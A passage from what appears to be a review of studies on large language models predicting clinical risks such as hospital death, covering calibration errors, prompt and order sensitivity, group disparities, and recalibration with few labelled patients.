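| Positive depression screen (Yang and colleagues) | 24.4% | Gemini 3 Flash | Too high |
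| Brain injury after a burst artery (Ay and colleagues) | 29.9% | GPT-5.5 Thinking | About right, later slightly high |
| Disability or death after brain haemorrhage (Matsumoto and colleagues) | 79.4% | GPT-5 | Too low |

The predicted risks are too high for rare outcomes, about right for those that occur in about 30% of patients, and too low for common ones. This pattern would be expected if the models lack information about local prevalence and their predictions default to a middle value. If so, overestimation is common in hospital studies mainly because most of the outcomes studied are rare. MedJev's ECE of 0.286 equals the gap between its average prediction and the death rate, which can happen only if no risk group's average prediction was too low.

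There are exceptions to this pattern, and five results can't establish a rule, especially since each comes from a different model, prompt and group of patients. GPT-3.5 gave low risks for the same rare transfers to intensive care that GPT-4 overestimated. GPT-4o-mini's ECE of 0.027 for sepsis means that its average prediction was within three percentage points of the observed rate. So the direction of the error depends on the model as well as the outcome. A proper test would use one model to predict rare and common outcomes in the same patients. Ren and colleagues' 316 tasks come close, but many of them define the outcome by splitting a numerical column at the median, so about half the rows have it.

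The studies agree more on the size of the errors. Jang and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.239 for gpt-oss-120b on clinical measurements recorded over time, and GPT-4o-mini had a similar median (0.243) on Ren and colleagues' tables. An average error of 24 percentage points is too large for any protocol that treats patients above a 10% or 20% risk. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of deaths after brain haemorrhage, also advises caution in reading such numbers as clinical risks without calibration.

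### Differences between groups of patients

A model can be calibrated on average and still overestimate risk in one group while underestimating it in another. In the census data, Cruz and colleagues found that the tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people probabilities of a high income that were on average 0.17 lower than those it gave Asian people with the same true chance. This gap and the 0.13 gap for Yi 34B were the two largest. Most models showed no striking gap, and in some base models the gap ran in the opposite direction.

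An error of the same size in predicting illness rather than income could lead a hospital to deny treatment to people who need it. If the hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, and the model underestimates one group's risk by 17 percentage points, patients in that group would need a true risk above 37% to be treated.

The clinical studies provide less evidence on this. Brown and colleagues compared patients by race, sex and age, using two fairness measures based on yes-or-no predictions. One is the difference between two groups in the share of patients the model flags. The other is the average of the two groups' differences in sensitivity and specificity. On both measures, 0 is best. GPT-4 without examples scored closer to 0 than CatBoost in all 12 comparisons, and GPT-4 with examples did so in 10.

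This is a weak argument for GPT-4. A model that flags nobody, or flags patients at random, gets a perfect 0 on both measures, and GPT-4 performed close to chance. Brown and colleagues also suspect that the apparent fairness came with a trade-off of worse predictions for every group. Flagging equal shares of each group isn't always desirable either, since people over 50 may need intensive care more often than younger people. Neither measure shows whether a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to the same outcome rate in both groups.

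Yang and colleagues compared male and female students. With two labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4-mini had a specificity 6.6 percentage points lower for women in one year group, and a sensitivity 12.8 points higher for women in another. Logistic regression showed similar differences in the first group, so the differences there may reflect real differences between the students' scores rather than a bias of the language model.

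None of these clinical studies compares calibration intercepts and slopes by race. The census results are a reason to make this comparison before a hospital corrects a model's predicted risks, because applying the same correction to all patients would not remove a gap between groups.

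## Experiments that change the prompt or the patient's values

A benchmark score usually comes from one prompt, so it can't show how much the result depends on the wording. Researchers can test this by changing only the wording or the order of the facts and running the model again. Each patient's true risk stays the same, so the prediction should too. Researchers can also change one of a patient's values and leave the rest alone. If they raise the heart rate to 150, for example, the predicted risk should rise. Neither test needs known outcomes, so a hospital without labelled patients can use both, but a model can pass them and still predict badly.

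### One group of patients, four prompts

In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated the risk of death in hospital for 435 intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain, of whom 86 (19.8%) died. The inputs were 18 variables from the time of admission, including pupil reaction, Glasgow Coma Scale scores and use of drugs to raise blood pressure.

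The researchers entered the data into ChatGPT (GPT-5.3 Instant) in March 2026. They tested four prompts: a plain one, one with example patients who had died, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with both additions. They compared ChatGPT with an XGBoost model trained on 1,016 other patients from the same three hospitals. The counts below follow from the published sensitivities and specificities at a threshold of 0.5.

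| | AUROC | Deaths flagged (of 86) | Survivors flagged (of 349) | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.874 | 83 | 154 | 0.86 |
| Example deaths | 0.861 | 85 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning | 0.868 | 77 | 123 | 0.88 |
| Example deaths and reasoning | 0.864 | 77 | 115 | 0.74 |
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 50 | 17 | 0.16 |

Changing the prompt barely affects the AUROC, but it does affect which patients are classified as high-risk. A clinician using a threshold of 0.5 would classify 237 patients as high-risk with the plain prompt, and about a third of them die. Adding the example deaths to the prompt flags two more patients who die and 62 more who survive. Specificity ranges from 0.38 to 0.67 across the four prompts on the same patient data.

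At a threshold of 50%, each false alarm cancels one correct flag in the net benefit. The four prompts score between −0.30 and −0.09, all worse than treating no one. XGBoost scores 0.08, but it still misses 36 of the 86 deaths at this threshold.

Kuo and colleagues chose each "best" threshold with the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. With calibrated predictions, this index peaks at the prevalence, because flagging patients with an above-average risk adds a larger share of the deaths than of the survivors. XGBoost's best threshold of 0.16 is therefore close to the expected value, since 19.8% of patients died. GPT's best thresholds are far too high for calibrated risks. At those thresholds, each of the four prompts flags 64 or 65 patients who died and 84 to 88 who survived, so the wording mostly changed the scale of the predictions, not the ranking. A hospital that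 recalibrated the predictions would have to recalibrate again whenever someone edited the prompt.

The study includes no formal calibration analysis, and Kuo and colleagues warn against taking the thresholds as proof of miscalibration, but their figures give a lower limit for the average prediction. With the plain prompt, about 149 patients had a predicted risk of at least 86%, and another 88 had at least 50%. Even if all the others had a predicted risk of zero, the average would be (149 × 0.86 + 88 × 0.50) / 435 = 40%, twice the actual death rate. The same calculation gives minimum averages between 30% and 47% for the other prompts, so GPT overestimated the risk on average with all four.

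The comparison between prompts is less reliable. All the example patients had died, so the extra false alarms may come from the one-sided selection rather than from the use of examples. The researchers also submitted all 435 patients in one batch, and the model could have compared them with each other or applied one formula to every row. A doctor asking about a single patient might get a different answer. Nobody can repeat the test exactly, because the web interface didn't disclose the exact model version. Each prompt ran only once, so it is unknown how much the answers would vary if the same prompt were run again.

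### Asking the same question again

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different risk estimates. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by running their full test three times on one of their two datasets. They used GPT-5.6-Sol, a much newer model than most in the clinical literature. In each run, they gave it written descriptions of cancer patients, generated from structured variables, and asked it about survival over time.

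Across the runs, the standard deviation of a patient's predicted survival time within the first ten years averaged 0.23 years, or about three months. The concordance index, which extends the AUROC to survival times, had a standard deviation of at most 0.006 for any type of cancer. Random variation was therefore a minor problem for GPT-5.6-Sol and did not explain why it ranked patients less well than conventional survival models in every cancer type.

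Models may be less consistent on tasks that require longer answers. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) ran a prescription review system ten times for each patient. The quality of the reviews was highly consistent for only 14% of patients. This result measures variation in the quality of written reviews, not in predicted risk, but it suggests that a hospital should run its own prompt several times before trusting a single answer.

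### Order, format and units

The order of the facts can matter far more than repetition. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) tested this using data from children with suspected appendicitis at two German hospitals. The task was to diagnose a present condition rather than predict a future one. The researchers turned each child's values into a first-person account, which a small language model rewrote to sound natural. For the altered version, they swapped the two halves of the account before the model rewrote it.

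| | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, swapped | Appendicitis diagnoses, original | Appendicitis diagnoses, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Regensburg | 74.8% | 62.4% | 103 | 124 |
| o3-pro, Regensburg | 75.2% | 51.5% | 122 | 146 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Regensburg | 69.3% | 58.4% | 76 | 108 |
| GPT-5.5, Düsseldorf | 70.8% | 79.7% | 162 | 209 |
| o3-pro, Düsseldorf | 72.4% | 79.4% | 179 | 220 |
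| Claude Opus 4.7, Düsseldorf | 70.4% | 76.1% | 167 | 214 |

After the swap, all three models diagnosed appendicitis more often at both hospitals. This raised accuracy in Düsseldorf, where 76% of the children had appendicitis, but lowered it in Regensburg, where 43% had it and the models raised more false alarms. The swap did more than shift the models' threshold, since o3-pro also found fewer of the real cases in Regensburg, 67 instead of 79, and performed close to chance.

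The second rewriting changed the wording as well as the order and could have introduced errors. When Bateni and Abdolali checked 31 of the rewritten Regensburg accounts, 17 contained at least one deviation from the original data. Most of the facts must still have been intact, because a separate system that extracted the values from the accounts and passed them to XGBoost lost only about four percentage points of accuracy in Regensburg. Sensitivity to order therefore remains a concern with fairly recent models, at least when the values are presented as a narrative.

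Order effects are sometimes small. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) describes a Llama-based system that compares patients two at a time. Fixing which patient came first, instead of shuffling the order, changed its concordance index for death in intensive care by about 0.001. Column order has no effect on logistic regression, but it does affect some models that are not trained on text. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the accuracy of versions of TabPFN and TabICL typically differed by 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points between the best and worst column orders, and by about 8 on the most affected tables.

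Whether the values are given as a list or as sentences seems to matter less. *From Many to Meaningful* (2026) uses a list in its kidney disease screening method, citing earlier evidence that lists perform about as well as sentences. That evidence concerns average performance, and two formats with the same average can still lead to different predictions for the same patient.

A hospital can't rely on the model's own uncertainty to find its errors, because the model can give the same wrong answer about a patient even when the prompt changes. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites a finding by Ganesh and colleagues that uncertainty identifies the questions whose answers change with the prompt, but not the ones the model gets wrong.

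The effect of changing units is the largest gap in these experiments. A clean test would give a model the same creatinine as 1.9 mg/dL and as 168 µmol/L and compare the predicted risks, but no published study appears to have done this with structured patient data. Unit mistakes do occur in medical calculations, a related task. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) has a separate error category for them, which includes putting a creatinine in µmol/L straight into a formula that expects mg/dL.

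### Missing and irrelevant information

The fact that a test was not done can help predict risk, but a prompt that leaves out unmeasured tests doesn't show it. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, tested whether writing "Not measured" would help. They gave Qwen-3 models of four sizes the laboratory results from the first 48 hours for 500 coronary care unit patients in MIMIC-IV, and asked them to estimate the risk of death in hospital.

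They scored the answers by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50% for everyone scores 0.693.

| Prompt | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured tests left out | 1.069 | 0.618 | 0.533 | 0.595 |
| Unmeasured tests marked "Not measured" | 1.047 | 0.633 | 0.534 | 0.572 |
| Marked, with a hint that gaps may be informative | 0.878 | 0.609 | 0.568 | 0.644 |
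| Marked, with an explanation of what gaps mean | 0.836 | 0.507 | 0.426 | 0.489 |

Marking missing values made almost no difference on average, although it changed predictions for individual patients in both directions. A general hint made the two largest models worse. Only an explicit explanation, for instance that doctors may omit a test because the patient is stable, improved all four models.

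Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that instructions can teach a model to use missing values, but the averages are also consistent with a simpler explanation. If most patients lack some tests, telling a model that missing tests suggest stability will lower the predicted risk for nearly everyone. If the model was overestimating risk, as untrained models often do when few patients die, this alone would improve the log loss. One could check by giving the model an instruction that lowers all risks without mentioning missing tests.

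The opposite problem is a record full of facts that shouldn't matter. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) invented 50 psychiatric patients with 15 relevant characteristics each and asked four models to estimate each patient's risk of hospitalisation. They then added up to 50 details such as eye colour or a liking for chocolate, five at a time, and repeated each prompt five times. They measured the absolute change in estimated risk from the average without these details.

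The biggest change came with the first five details, and the researchers interpret this as heightened sensitivity to the first irrelevant facts. It may instead be an artefact of the measure, because the change is zero at the starting point by definition and random variation makes it positive when the model is queried again, even if the new details have no effect.

A change that keeps growing as more details are added is better evidence. At the study's corrected significance level, GPT-4o mini showed such growth with all four prompts, Llama 3.3 70B with three, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one and Gemini 2.5 Flash with none. Claude, the newest of the four models, therefore still showed the effect, but much less consistently than GPT-4o mini. A prompt that asked for formal, causal reasoning tended to produce larger changes, perhaps because it required the model to assign a contribution to every detail.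 Since the patients are invented and have no outcomes, the experiment can't show which predictions were better.

### Telling the model what errors cost

A clinician who distrusts a model's risk estimates might instead ask it for a decision and explain how bad each kind of error would be. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on the 768 women in the Pima diabetes dataset. Two Qwen-2.5 and two Llama-3.1 models, all from 2024, classified each woman's risk as high or low. The prompts stated how bad a missed case was relative to a false alarm, with ratios from 20:1 to 1:20 and three different phrasings.

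These ratios should have a large effect, because the right threshold is 1/21 (4.8%) if a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and 20/21 (95%) if a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a missed case. The models should therefore lean further towards "high" as missed cases become relatively worse, and further towards "low" as false alarms do.

Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing responded correctly to the stated penalties for both kinds of error. More often, a larger penalty shifted the answer in the same direction regardless of which error it applied to. Liu and colleagues could use the models' internal activations to separate women with and without diabetes with an AUROC of up to 0.83, about as well as conventional classifiers do on this dataset. The models therefore had usable information about risk but failed to combine it with the stated penalties. Newer models may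 do this better, but a hospital can avoid the problem by getting a calibrated risk estimate and applying the threshold itself.

### Changing the patient's values

A model's prediction should change when the patient's values change. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models on 1,001 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV, of whom 7% died in hospital. They altered one vital sign or demographic characteristic at a time, creating 166,731 altered records. They did this in both the free-text admission notes and short templates that contained only the variables under study.

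For vital signs, the researchers divided each scale into normal, low or high, and very low or very high. The predicted risk of death should rise as a value moves away from normal and fall as it returns. On average, the prediction moved in the expected direction 88% of the time with templates and 67% of the time with full notes, where 50% would be expected from random changes. The surrounding text in the notes may have diluted the effect of a single number, so the difference gives some support for giving the models structured values.

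Predictions that move in the expected direction can still be inaccurate. The same models also predicted length of stay, divided into four groups of about equal size. With templates, their predictions moved in the expected direction 81% of the time, but only 26% of the predicted groups were correct, compared with 25% for guessing. For mortality, gpt-oss-120b had an accuracy of 93%, the same as predicting that nobody dies. Its yes-or-no answer changed in only 1.6% of the altered templates, although its predicted risk moved in the expected direction in 82%.

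The definition of "expected" also has problems. *DeVisE* counts a systolic blood pressure of 90 to 119 mmHg as normal and 120 to 139 as high. By this standard, the hypothetical woman with pneumonia gets worse when her pressure rises from 94 to 125, though most intensive care doctors would consider that an improvement. Lowering her predicted risk would count as an error, so some of the apparent errors may be clinically correct. Changing one value alone can also create impossible combinations, such as a diastolic pressure higher than the systolic.

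Age had the strongest effect of the demographic characteristics. Changing only the patient's sex or ethnicity had a small average effect on the predicted length of stay, but it changed the predicted group in up to 23% of cases. Where the difference was significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues note that this matches known disparities in care. A model could therefore become more accurate by reproducing such a disparity, and this test can't determine whether it should.

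Removing values shows which ones a prediction depends on. In 1,562 patients with lung cancer, Zambrano Chaves and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol's average error was 2.35 years with all the variables, 2.39 years with only those describing the state of the disease, such as its stage, and 3.00 years with only the treatment variables.

Asking a model which variables matter is less reliable than changing their values and seeing how its predictions change. When Kuo and colleagues asked GPT to rank their 18 variables, its rankings correlated at only 0.32 to 0.47 with the variables' importance in XGBoost. GPT ranked the motor score of the Glasgow Coma Scale near the top, while XGBoost ranked it near the bottom. Both rankings could be reasonable, because the motor score overlaps with the eye-opening score, and a tree that already uses one gains little from the other.

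Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, used LLMs' answers to estimate the weight of each risk factor. They simulated 20,000 people with random values for 20 risk factors, asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for each person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and fitted a linear regression to the answers. The regression has one weight per variable, much like the coefficients of a conventional model, but was fitted without data on real outcomes.

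Most weights had the same sign in all three models, but the weight for waist-to-hip ratio was nine times as large in Claude's formula as in GPT-4's, and Gemini's formula made high uric acid slightly protective, contrary to the medical evidence. The formulas still ranked 357,113 UK Biobank participants well. GPT-4's had a concordance index of 0.736, compared with 0.726 for the American risk equations that doctors use. This is good evidence that language models can get useful weights from text. The predicted risks were again too high, averaging 13.7% for GPT-4, 11.8% for Claude and 7.9% for Gemini, when 6.4% of participants had a major cardiovascular event. The American equations also averaged 7.9%.

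The same method showed that some models adjust kidney function estimates for race, which they should not do. Doctors estimate kidney function from age, sex and creatinine, and an older equation raised the result by 15.9% for Black patients. Medical societies have since abandoned that adjustment as unfounded. Han and colleagues found that GPT-4 raised its estimates by 15.3% for Black patients and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22.7%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro raised them by only 0.8%. If a white patient's estimate were 55, a Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine would get about 63 from GPT-4 and 67 from Claude. Doctors look for chronic kidney disease when the estimate is below 60, so they could miss it in the Black patient.

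## What a small number of labelled local patients adds

A language model that hasn't been trained for the task can rank patients well by their risk of death and still give risks many times too high. A hospital that looks up what happened to 50 or 200 past patients can use those outcomes to correct the probabilities without changing the ranking. It can also try to improve the ranking by putting those patients in the prompt or training a model on them. Correcting the probabilities usually takes fewer labelled patients than improving the ranking, but even 200 can be too few for an outcome as rare as death in hospital.

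### Three ways to correct a probability

The simplest method, intercept correction, adds the same constant to the log-odds of every prediction:

logit(p′) = a + logit(p)

Here p is the model's predicted risk and p′ is the corrected risk. The best-fitting a makes the corrected risks add up to the actual number of deaths, so a hospital needs only that total, not each patient's outcome. If 2.6% of its patients die, it can run the model on a few hundred recent admissions and adjust a until the average corrected risk is 2.6%. By the base-rate argument, this would fully correct a model that has only the prevalence wrong.

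Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999 for another kind of classifier, also multiplies the log-odds by a slope b:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

This is a logistic regression with the model's log-odds as its only input, the same equation that gives the calibration slope. A slope b below 1 makes exaggerated risks less extreme. Fitting b does require individual outcomes, because it depends on how much more often patients with a high predicted risk die than those with a moderate one.

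Temperature scaling divides the scores of all the answer options by a constant T before the softmax. For a yes-or-no question, that means:

logit(p′) = logit(p) / T

Temperature scaling suits a model that is overconfident or underconfident in its answers to multiple-choice questions. But it leaves a risk of 50% unchanged and moves risks above and below 50% in opposite directions, so it can't correct for a wrong prevalence.

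The table below applies the formulas to the figures for MedJev, which predicted an average risk of death of 31.2% where 2.6% of patients died. Each correction turns 31.2% into 2.6%. The slope of 0.5 is only an example.

| Predicted risk | Intercept only (a = −2.83) | Platt scaling (a = −3.23, b = 0.5) | Temperature (T = 0.218) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 1.3% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
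| 60% | 8.1% | 4.6% | 87% |
| 90% | 35% | 11% | over 99.9% |

Temperature scaling raises a predicted risk from 60% to 87% on a ward where nearly everyone survives. The other two methods give similar risks for typical patients but differ by a factor of three for a patient with a predicted risk of 90%, so the slope matters most for the sickest patients.

None of these corrections changes the AUROC as long as b is positive, because patients stay in the same order when ranked by p′ instead of p. A negative b would reverse that order and turn an AUROC of 0.926 into 0.074. Fitting to a handful of labels can produce a negative b, for example if the only death among them had a low predicted risk.

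Two methods used later in this section are more flexible than Platt scaling. Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a non-decreasing step function fitted to the labelled patients. Patients on the same step get the same predicted risk, and these ties can lower the AUROC slightly. Beta calibration uses three constants, logit(p′) = c + a × ln(p) − b × ln(1 − p), so it can adjust risks near 0 differently from risks near 1. When a = b, it is equivalent to Platt scaling.

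### MedJev's ranking and its probabilities

Lee and colleagues, who built MedJev, ran the most detailed test of recalibration with few labels. MedJev is a small model with 9 billion weights, based on the general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B. It answers a structured question about a patient in one step, without writing any text, and takes the risk from the token probabilities of the answer options. This avoids the round numbers that models give when asked to state a risk and the false certainty that follows written reasoning. MedJev runs on a laptop and takes about two seconds per patient.

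The researchers tested it on MIMIC-IV and its emergency department records. For death in hospital and long stays, the prediction time was 24 hours after admission. The model received the previous year's events as JSON, without the diagnoses coded at discharge, so these results are real forecasts. For comparison, they trained XGBoost on up to 1,000 labelled patients per outcome.

| Outcome | Prevalence | AUROC: MedJev | AUROC: XGBoost | ECE: MedJev | ECE: MedJev, recalibrated |
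|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 2.6% | 0.926 | 0.902 | 0.286 | 0.007 |
| Stay over 7 days | 22.9% | 0.688 | 0.719 | 0.191 | 0.027 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 20.5% | 0.671 | 0.684 | 0.272 | 0.024 |
| Emergency admission, at triage | 37.9% | 0.745 | 0.809 | 0.147 | 0.041 |
| Emergency admission, after 2 hours | 44.9% | 0.742 | 0.824 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

XGBoost was clearly better than MedJev at predicting which emergency patients the hospital would admit, by 0.064 at triage (95% confidence interval 0.034 to 0.093) and 0.081 two hours after arrival (0.053 to 0.113). On the other three outcomes, the difference between the two models could be due to chance. However, a logistic regression on the words in the record beat MedJev on long stays, with an AUROC of 0.734. Lee and colleagues suggest that local policies and resources explain the difference.

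MedJev's predicted risks of death were far too high, averaging 31.2% when 2.6% of patients died. The log-odds of these two risks are −0.79 and −3.62, a difference of 2.83, so the predicted odds were about 17 times too high. This is an approximation, because the log-odds of an average risk differ from the average of the log-odds. When predictions vary between patients, the constant that must be subtracted from each patient's log-odds to bring the average risk down to 2.6% is somewhat larger than 2.83.

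For an invented 81-year-old woman in shock, with a lactate of 5.2 mmol/L, MedJev gave an 86% risk of death. Dividing the odds by 17 lowers the risk to 27%. With a slope of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the risk would be 9%. Lee and colleagues used Platt scaling but did not release the fitted constants, because the patient data are under a restricted licence. The constants would have supported the base-rate argument if the slope, b, was near 1.

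For death, the recalibrated ECE of 0.007 is lower than XGBoost's 0.014, but neither figure is remarkable for such a rare outcome. The much smaller Qwen3.5-2B had an ECE of 0.02 without correction, although its AUROC was only 0.711.

A correction fitted for one task may not suit another. Lee and colleagues fitted a temperature on medical exam questions and applied it to diagnostic cases, where it raised the ECE from 0.071 to 0.112. They also applied temperature scaling to predictions of which of six destinations emergency patients would go to next. The ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.08, but XGBoost's was 0.03. Temperature scaling has no separate constant to adjust for each destination's prevalence, which may be why so much of the error remained.

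### The test patients and the comparison

MedJev predicted death well, with an AUROC of 0.926, but the confidence interval is wide, from 0.881 to 0.960. The held-out data contained 33,234 admissions, of which 2.2% ended in death, but the published results come from a sample in which 2.6% did. Lee and colleagues do not state the size of this sample. Their confidence intervals for the emergency patients' destinations imply that they tested about 800 to 1,100 of the 42,625 available visits. If they also tested mortality on about 1,000 admissions, only about 26 of those patients died, which would help explain the wide interval. Using all 33,234 admissions, with about 730 deaths, would have narrowed it to roughly 0.91 to 0.94.

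Information about the test patients may also have leaked into MedJev's training. The researchers adapted the model on MIMIC-IV Note, a collection of free-text notes about patients from the same hospital, and they don't mention excluding the test patients. Discharge summaries usually reveal whether a patient died. But a leak could explain only part of the result, because Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model without this adaptation, had an AUROC of 0.899 on the same admissions, very close to XGBoost's 0.902. The notes probably added no more than about 0.027 to MedJev's AUROC, and other parts of its training may have contributed to that gain.

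The bigger problem is that this XGBoost model was a weak baseline. Its 1,000 labelled admissions would have included 22 to 26 deaths, while the full training data held 265,273 admissions and about 5,800 deaths. Shin and Kim's LightGBM, trained on far more MIMIC-IV patients, reached an AUROC of 0.953, although the two studies selected patients differently. MedJev's result is therefore best read as matching a conventional model trained on very little data. A hospital with an archive like Boston's would probably do better to train its own model.

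### One death in fifty labels

Lee and colleagues state in their abstract that 50 to 200 labelled patients are enough to recalibrate MedJev, and they report a resulting ECE of 0.007. In their detailed results, however, the average ECE with 200 labels ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across the outcomes, so the 0.007 probably comes from a larger number of labels. With 50 labels, the ECE for death was about 0.03, no better than predicting zero risk for everyone (0.026).

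At a death rate of 2.2%, 50 random admissions include about one death on average, and a third of such samples include none. Platt scaling then has no sensible solution, because the best fit to 50 survivors is a risk of zero for everyone. If there is a single death, the slope depends on where that patient ranked. The researchers averaged over ten random draws for each number of labels, but they don't describe balancing the draws by outcome or a rule for draws without a death. If many of the corrections pushed all the risks towards zero, one would expect an ECE of about 0.03.

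Two hundred labels are better but still leave the prevalence uncertain. Four deaths among 200 patients are compatible with a true death rate from 0.8% to 5.0%. The hospital's statistics, which cover every admission, would give a far more precise figure. For a rare outcome, an intercept correction based on last year's death rate may therefore work better than Platt scaling on 50 labelled patients, provided the death rate describes the same kind of patient. For example, MedJev's predictions are for people still in hospital after 24 hours, so the death rate should cover only those patients.

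To estimate the slope as well, the hospital could select records by outcome. A sample of 25 patients who died and 25 who survived gives a much more precise estimate of the slope than 50 random patients. The fitted intercept would be wrong, since half of this sample died, but the hospital could correct it afterwards using the true death rate.

Small random samples are less of a problem for common outcomes. Fifty emergency visits include about 20 admissions, enough for a rough estimate of both constants.

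### How soon a trained model catches up

The same labels could train a conventional model instead. Lee and colleagues trained XGBoost and the word-based logistic regression on between 25 and 1,000 patients and recorded how many patients were needed for either model to match MedJev's AUROC. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how many of those patients had the outcome, based on its prevalence in the full data.

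| Outcome | Labels needed to match MedJev | Patients with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency admission, after 2 hours | about 100 | about 47 |
| Emergency admission, at triage | about 200 | about 74 |
| Stay over 7 days | about 200 | about 43 |
| Readmission within 30 days | about 1,000 | about 200 |
| Death in hospital | more than 1,000 | more than 22 |

Neither conventional model caught up with MedJev on death, but they had few deaths to learn from (last column). On the other outcomes, they needed between 43 and 200 patients with the outcome to catch up, whereas the experiment stopped at about 22 deaths. Reaching 43 deaths would take roughly 2,000 labelled admissions, and reaching 200 would take about 9,000. MedJev may well be better at predicting death, but this experiment can't show whether its lead reflects that or the shortage of deaths.

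An earlier study, *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022), found a similar crossover. The researchers turned table rows into text and asked T0, a language model with 11 billion weights, to classify them. The tables included one on diabetes and one on heart disease. T0 matched or beat gradient-boosted trees with up to 256 labelled rows, and was considerably better when there were very few. The researchers also used records from an American health insurer to predict death among people over 70, as well as surgery and hospital stays. They shortened the long patient histories because T0 could read only about 400 words at a time.

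In *TabLLM*, which later work often cites as the origin of few-shot prediction from tables, Hegselmann and colleagues used labelled patients to fine-tune a small part of T0's weights, not as examples in the prompt. Without any labels, the model still did better than guessing on most of the tables. Much of its lead when labels were few therefore came from its earlier training, which a tree trained on four patients does not have.

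### Labelled patients in the prompt

In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Erwan Bigan and Stéphane Dufour tested in-context learning with GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B on three clinical datasets. The datasets were published after both models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. One dataset covers death within 30 days among 1,205 emergency patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The other two involve diagnosis rather than forecasting. In one, the models had to tell whether stomach cancer had spread to the lymph nodes in 462 patients, and in the other, which of two types of acute leukaemia each of 584 patients had.

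Each prompt contained 10, 20 or 50 labelled patients and one new patient to classify. The researchers estimated the new patient's risk from the token probabilities of the answer. They repeated this with nine separate sets of labelled patients and tested each set on 400 other patients, which is better than relying on one set of ten, as ClinicRealm did. The conventional models were logistic regression, random forest, LightGBM and two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL.

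With ten labelled patients, the two language models had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.94, depending on the dataset, and both were clearly ahead of all five conventional models on all three datasets. With 20 patients, they were clearly ahead on sepsis and stomach cancer. With 50, neither had a clear lead over every conventional model on any dataset. The conventional models needed about 50 patients to reach the AUROC that the language models had with ten.

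The experiment then removed the medical context by renaming the variables C0, C1 and so on, converting the values to standardised numbers without units, and coding the outcomes as 0 and 1. The statistical patterns in the labelled patients' data were unchanged, but the language models' AUROC fell to the level of the conventional models. Their earlier lead must therefore have come from medical knowledge, not from a better way of learning from the labelled data.

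Bigan and Dufour also removed parts of the context separately, with 10 and 20 labelled patients:

- Leaving out the units had no effect on the AUROC. The models may have inferred them from the values of the labelled patients, so this doesn't show that units are unnecessary when a prompt contains only one patient.
- Giving the variables each other's names, or neutral names, lowered the AUROC for sepsis and leukaemia to somewhere between the results with full context and with none.
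- The same changes hardly affected the stomach cancer results. Most of those values are words or stages such as "T2", which have a medical meaning without the variable's name.

Wrong names did more harm than neutral ones for sepsis, but less for leukaemia. Bigan and Dufour have no firm explanation for this.

The study has no zero-shot result, so it doesn't measure what the ten patients added. Some of its findings suggest that they added little. Across the nine sets of labelled patients, AUROC varied 2 to 15 times less for the language models than for the conventional ones. This stability is useful, but it would also be expected of a model that makes little use of the examples. In Brown and colleagues' hospital study, five labelled patients raised GPT-4's AUROC by only about 0.01.

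The labelled sets were also more favourable than random ones. Bigan and Dufour selected them so that the share of patients with the outcome matched that of the whole dataset, which guaranteed at least one death in each group of ten sepsis patients. About 18% of random groups of ten would include no deaths. This selection probably helped the conventional models more, because they cannot learn to predict death from a group without deaths.

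### Calibration with ten to fifty patients

In Bigan and Dufour's study, the raw probabilities were poorly calibrated even with labelled patients in the prompt, and most were close to 0 or 1. The researchers then reused the same patients for recalibration. They predicted each patient's label from the others and fitted Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration to the results.

After any of these corrections, the Brier score was about as good as that of the best conventional model, but net benefit differed between the methods. Platt scaling compressed all the predicted risks into a narrow range, around 50% for stomach cancer and lower for the rarer outcomes. For stomach cancer and leukaemia, this lowered net benefit below that of the uncorrected predictions. Isotonic regression and beta calibration both did better, and the researchers chose beta calibration because isotonic regression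 assigns some patients the same risk.

Platt scaling's poor result here is consistent with its success with MedJev. MedJev's raw risks were too high, while those of GPT-4o and Llama were close to 0 or 1. With only ten patients, a few such extreme predictions that turn out wrong are enough to flatten the fitted slope.

With beta calibration, the average calibration curve over the nine sets was reasonably good, but the individual curves varied widely. A hospital with 20 labelled patients has only one set and could end up with any of those curves. It would also have no patients left to check the result on, whereas the study had 400.

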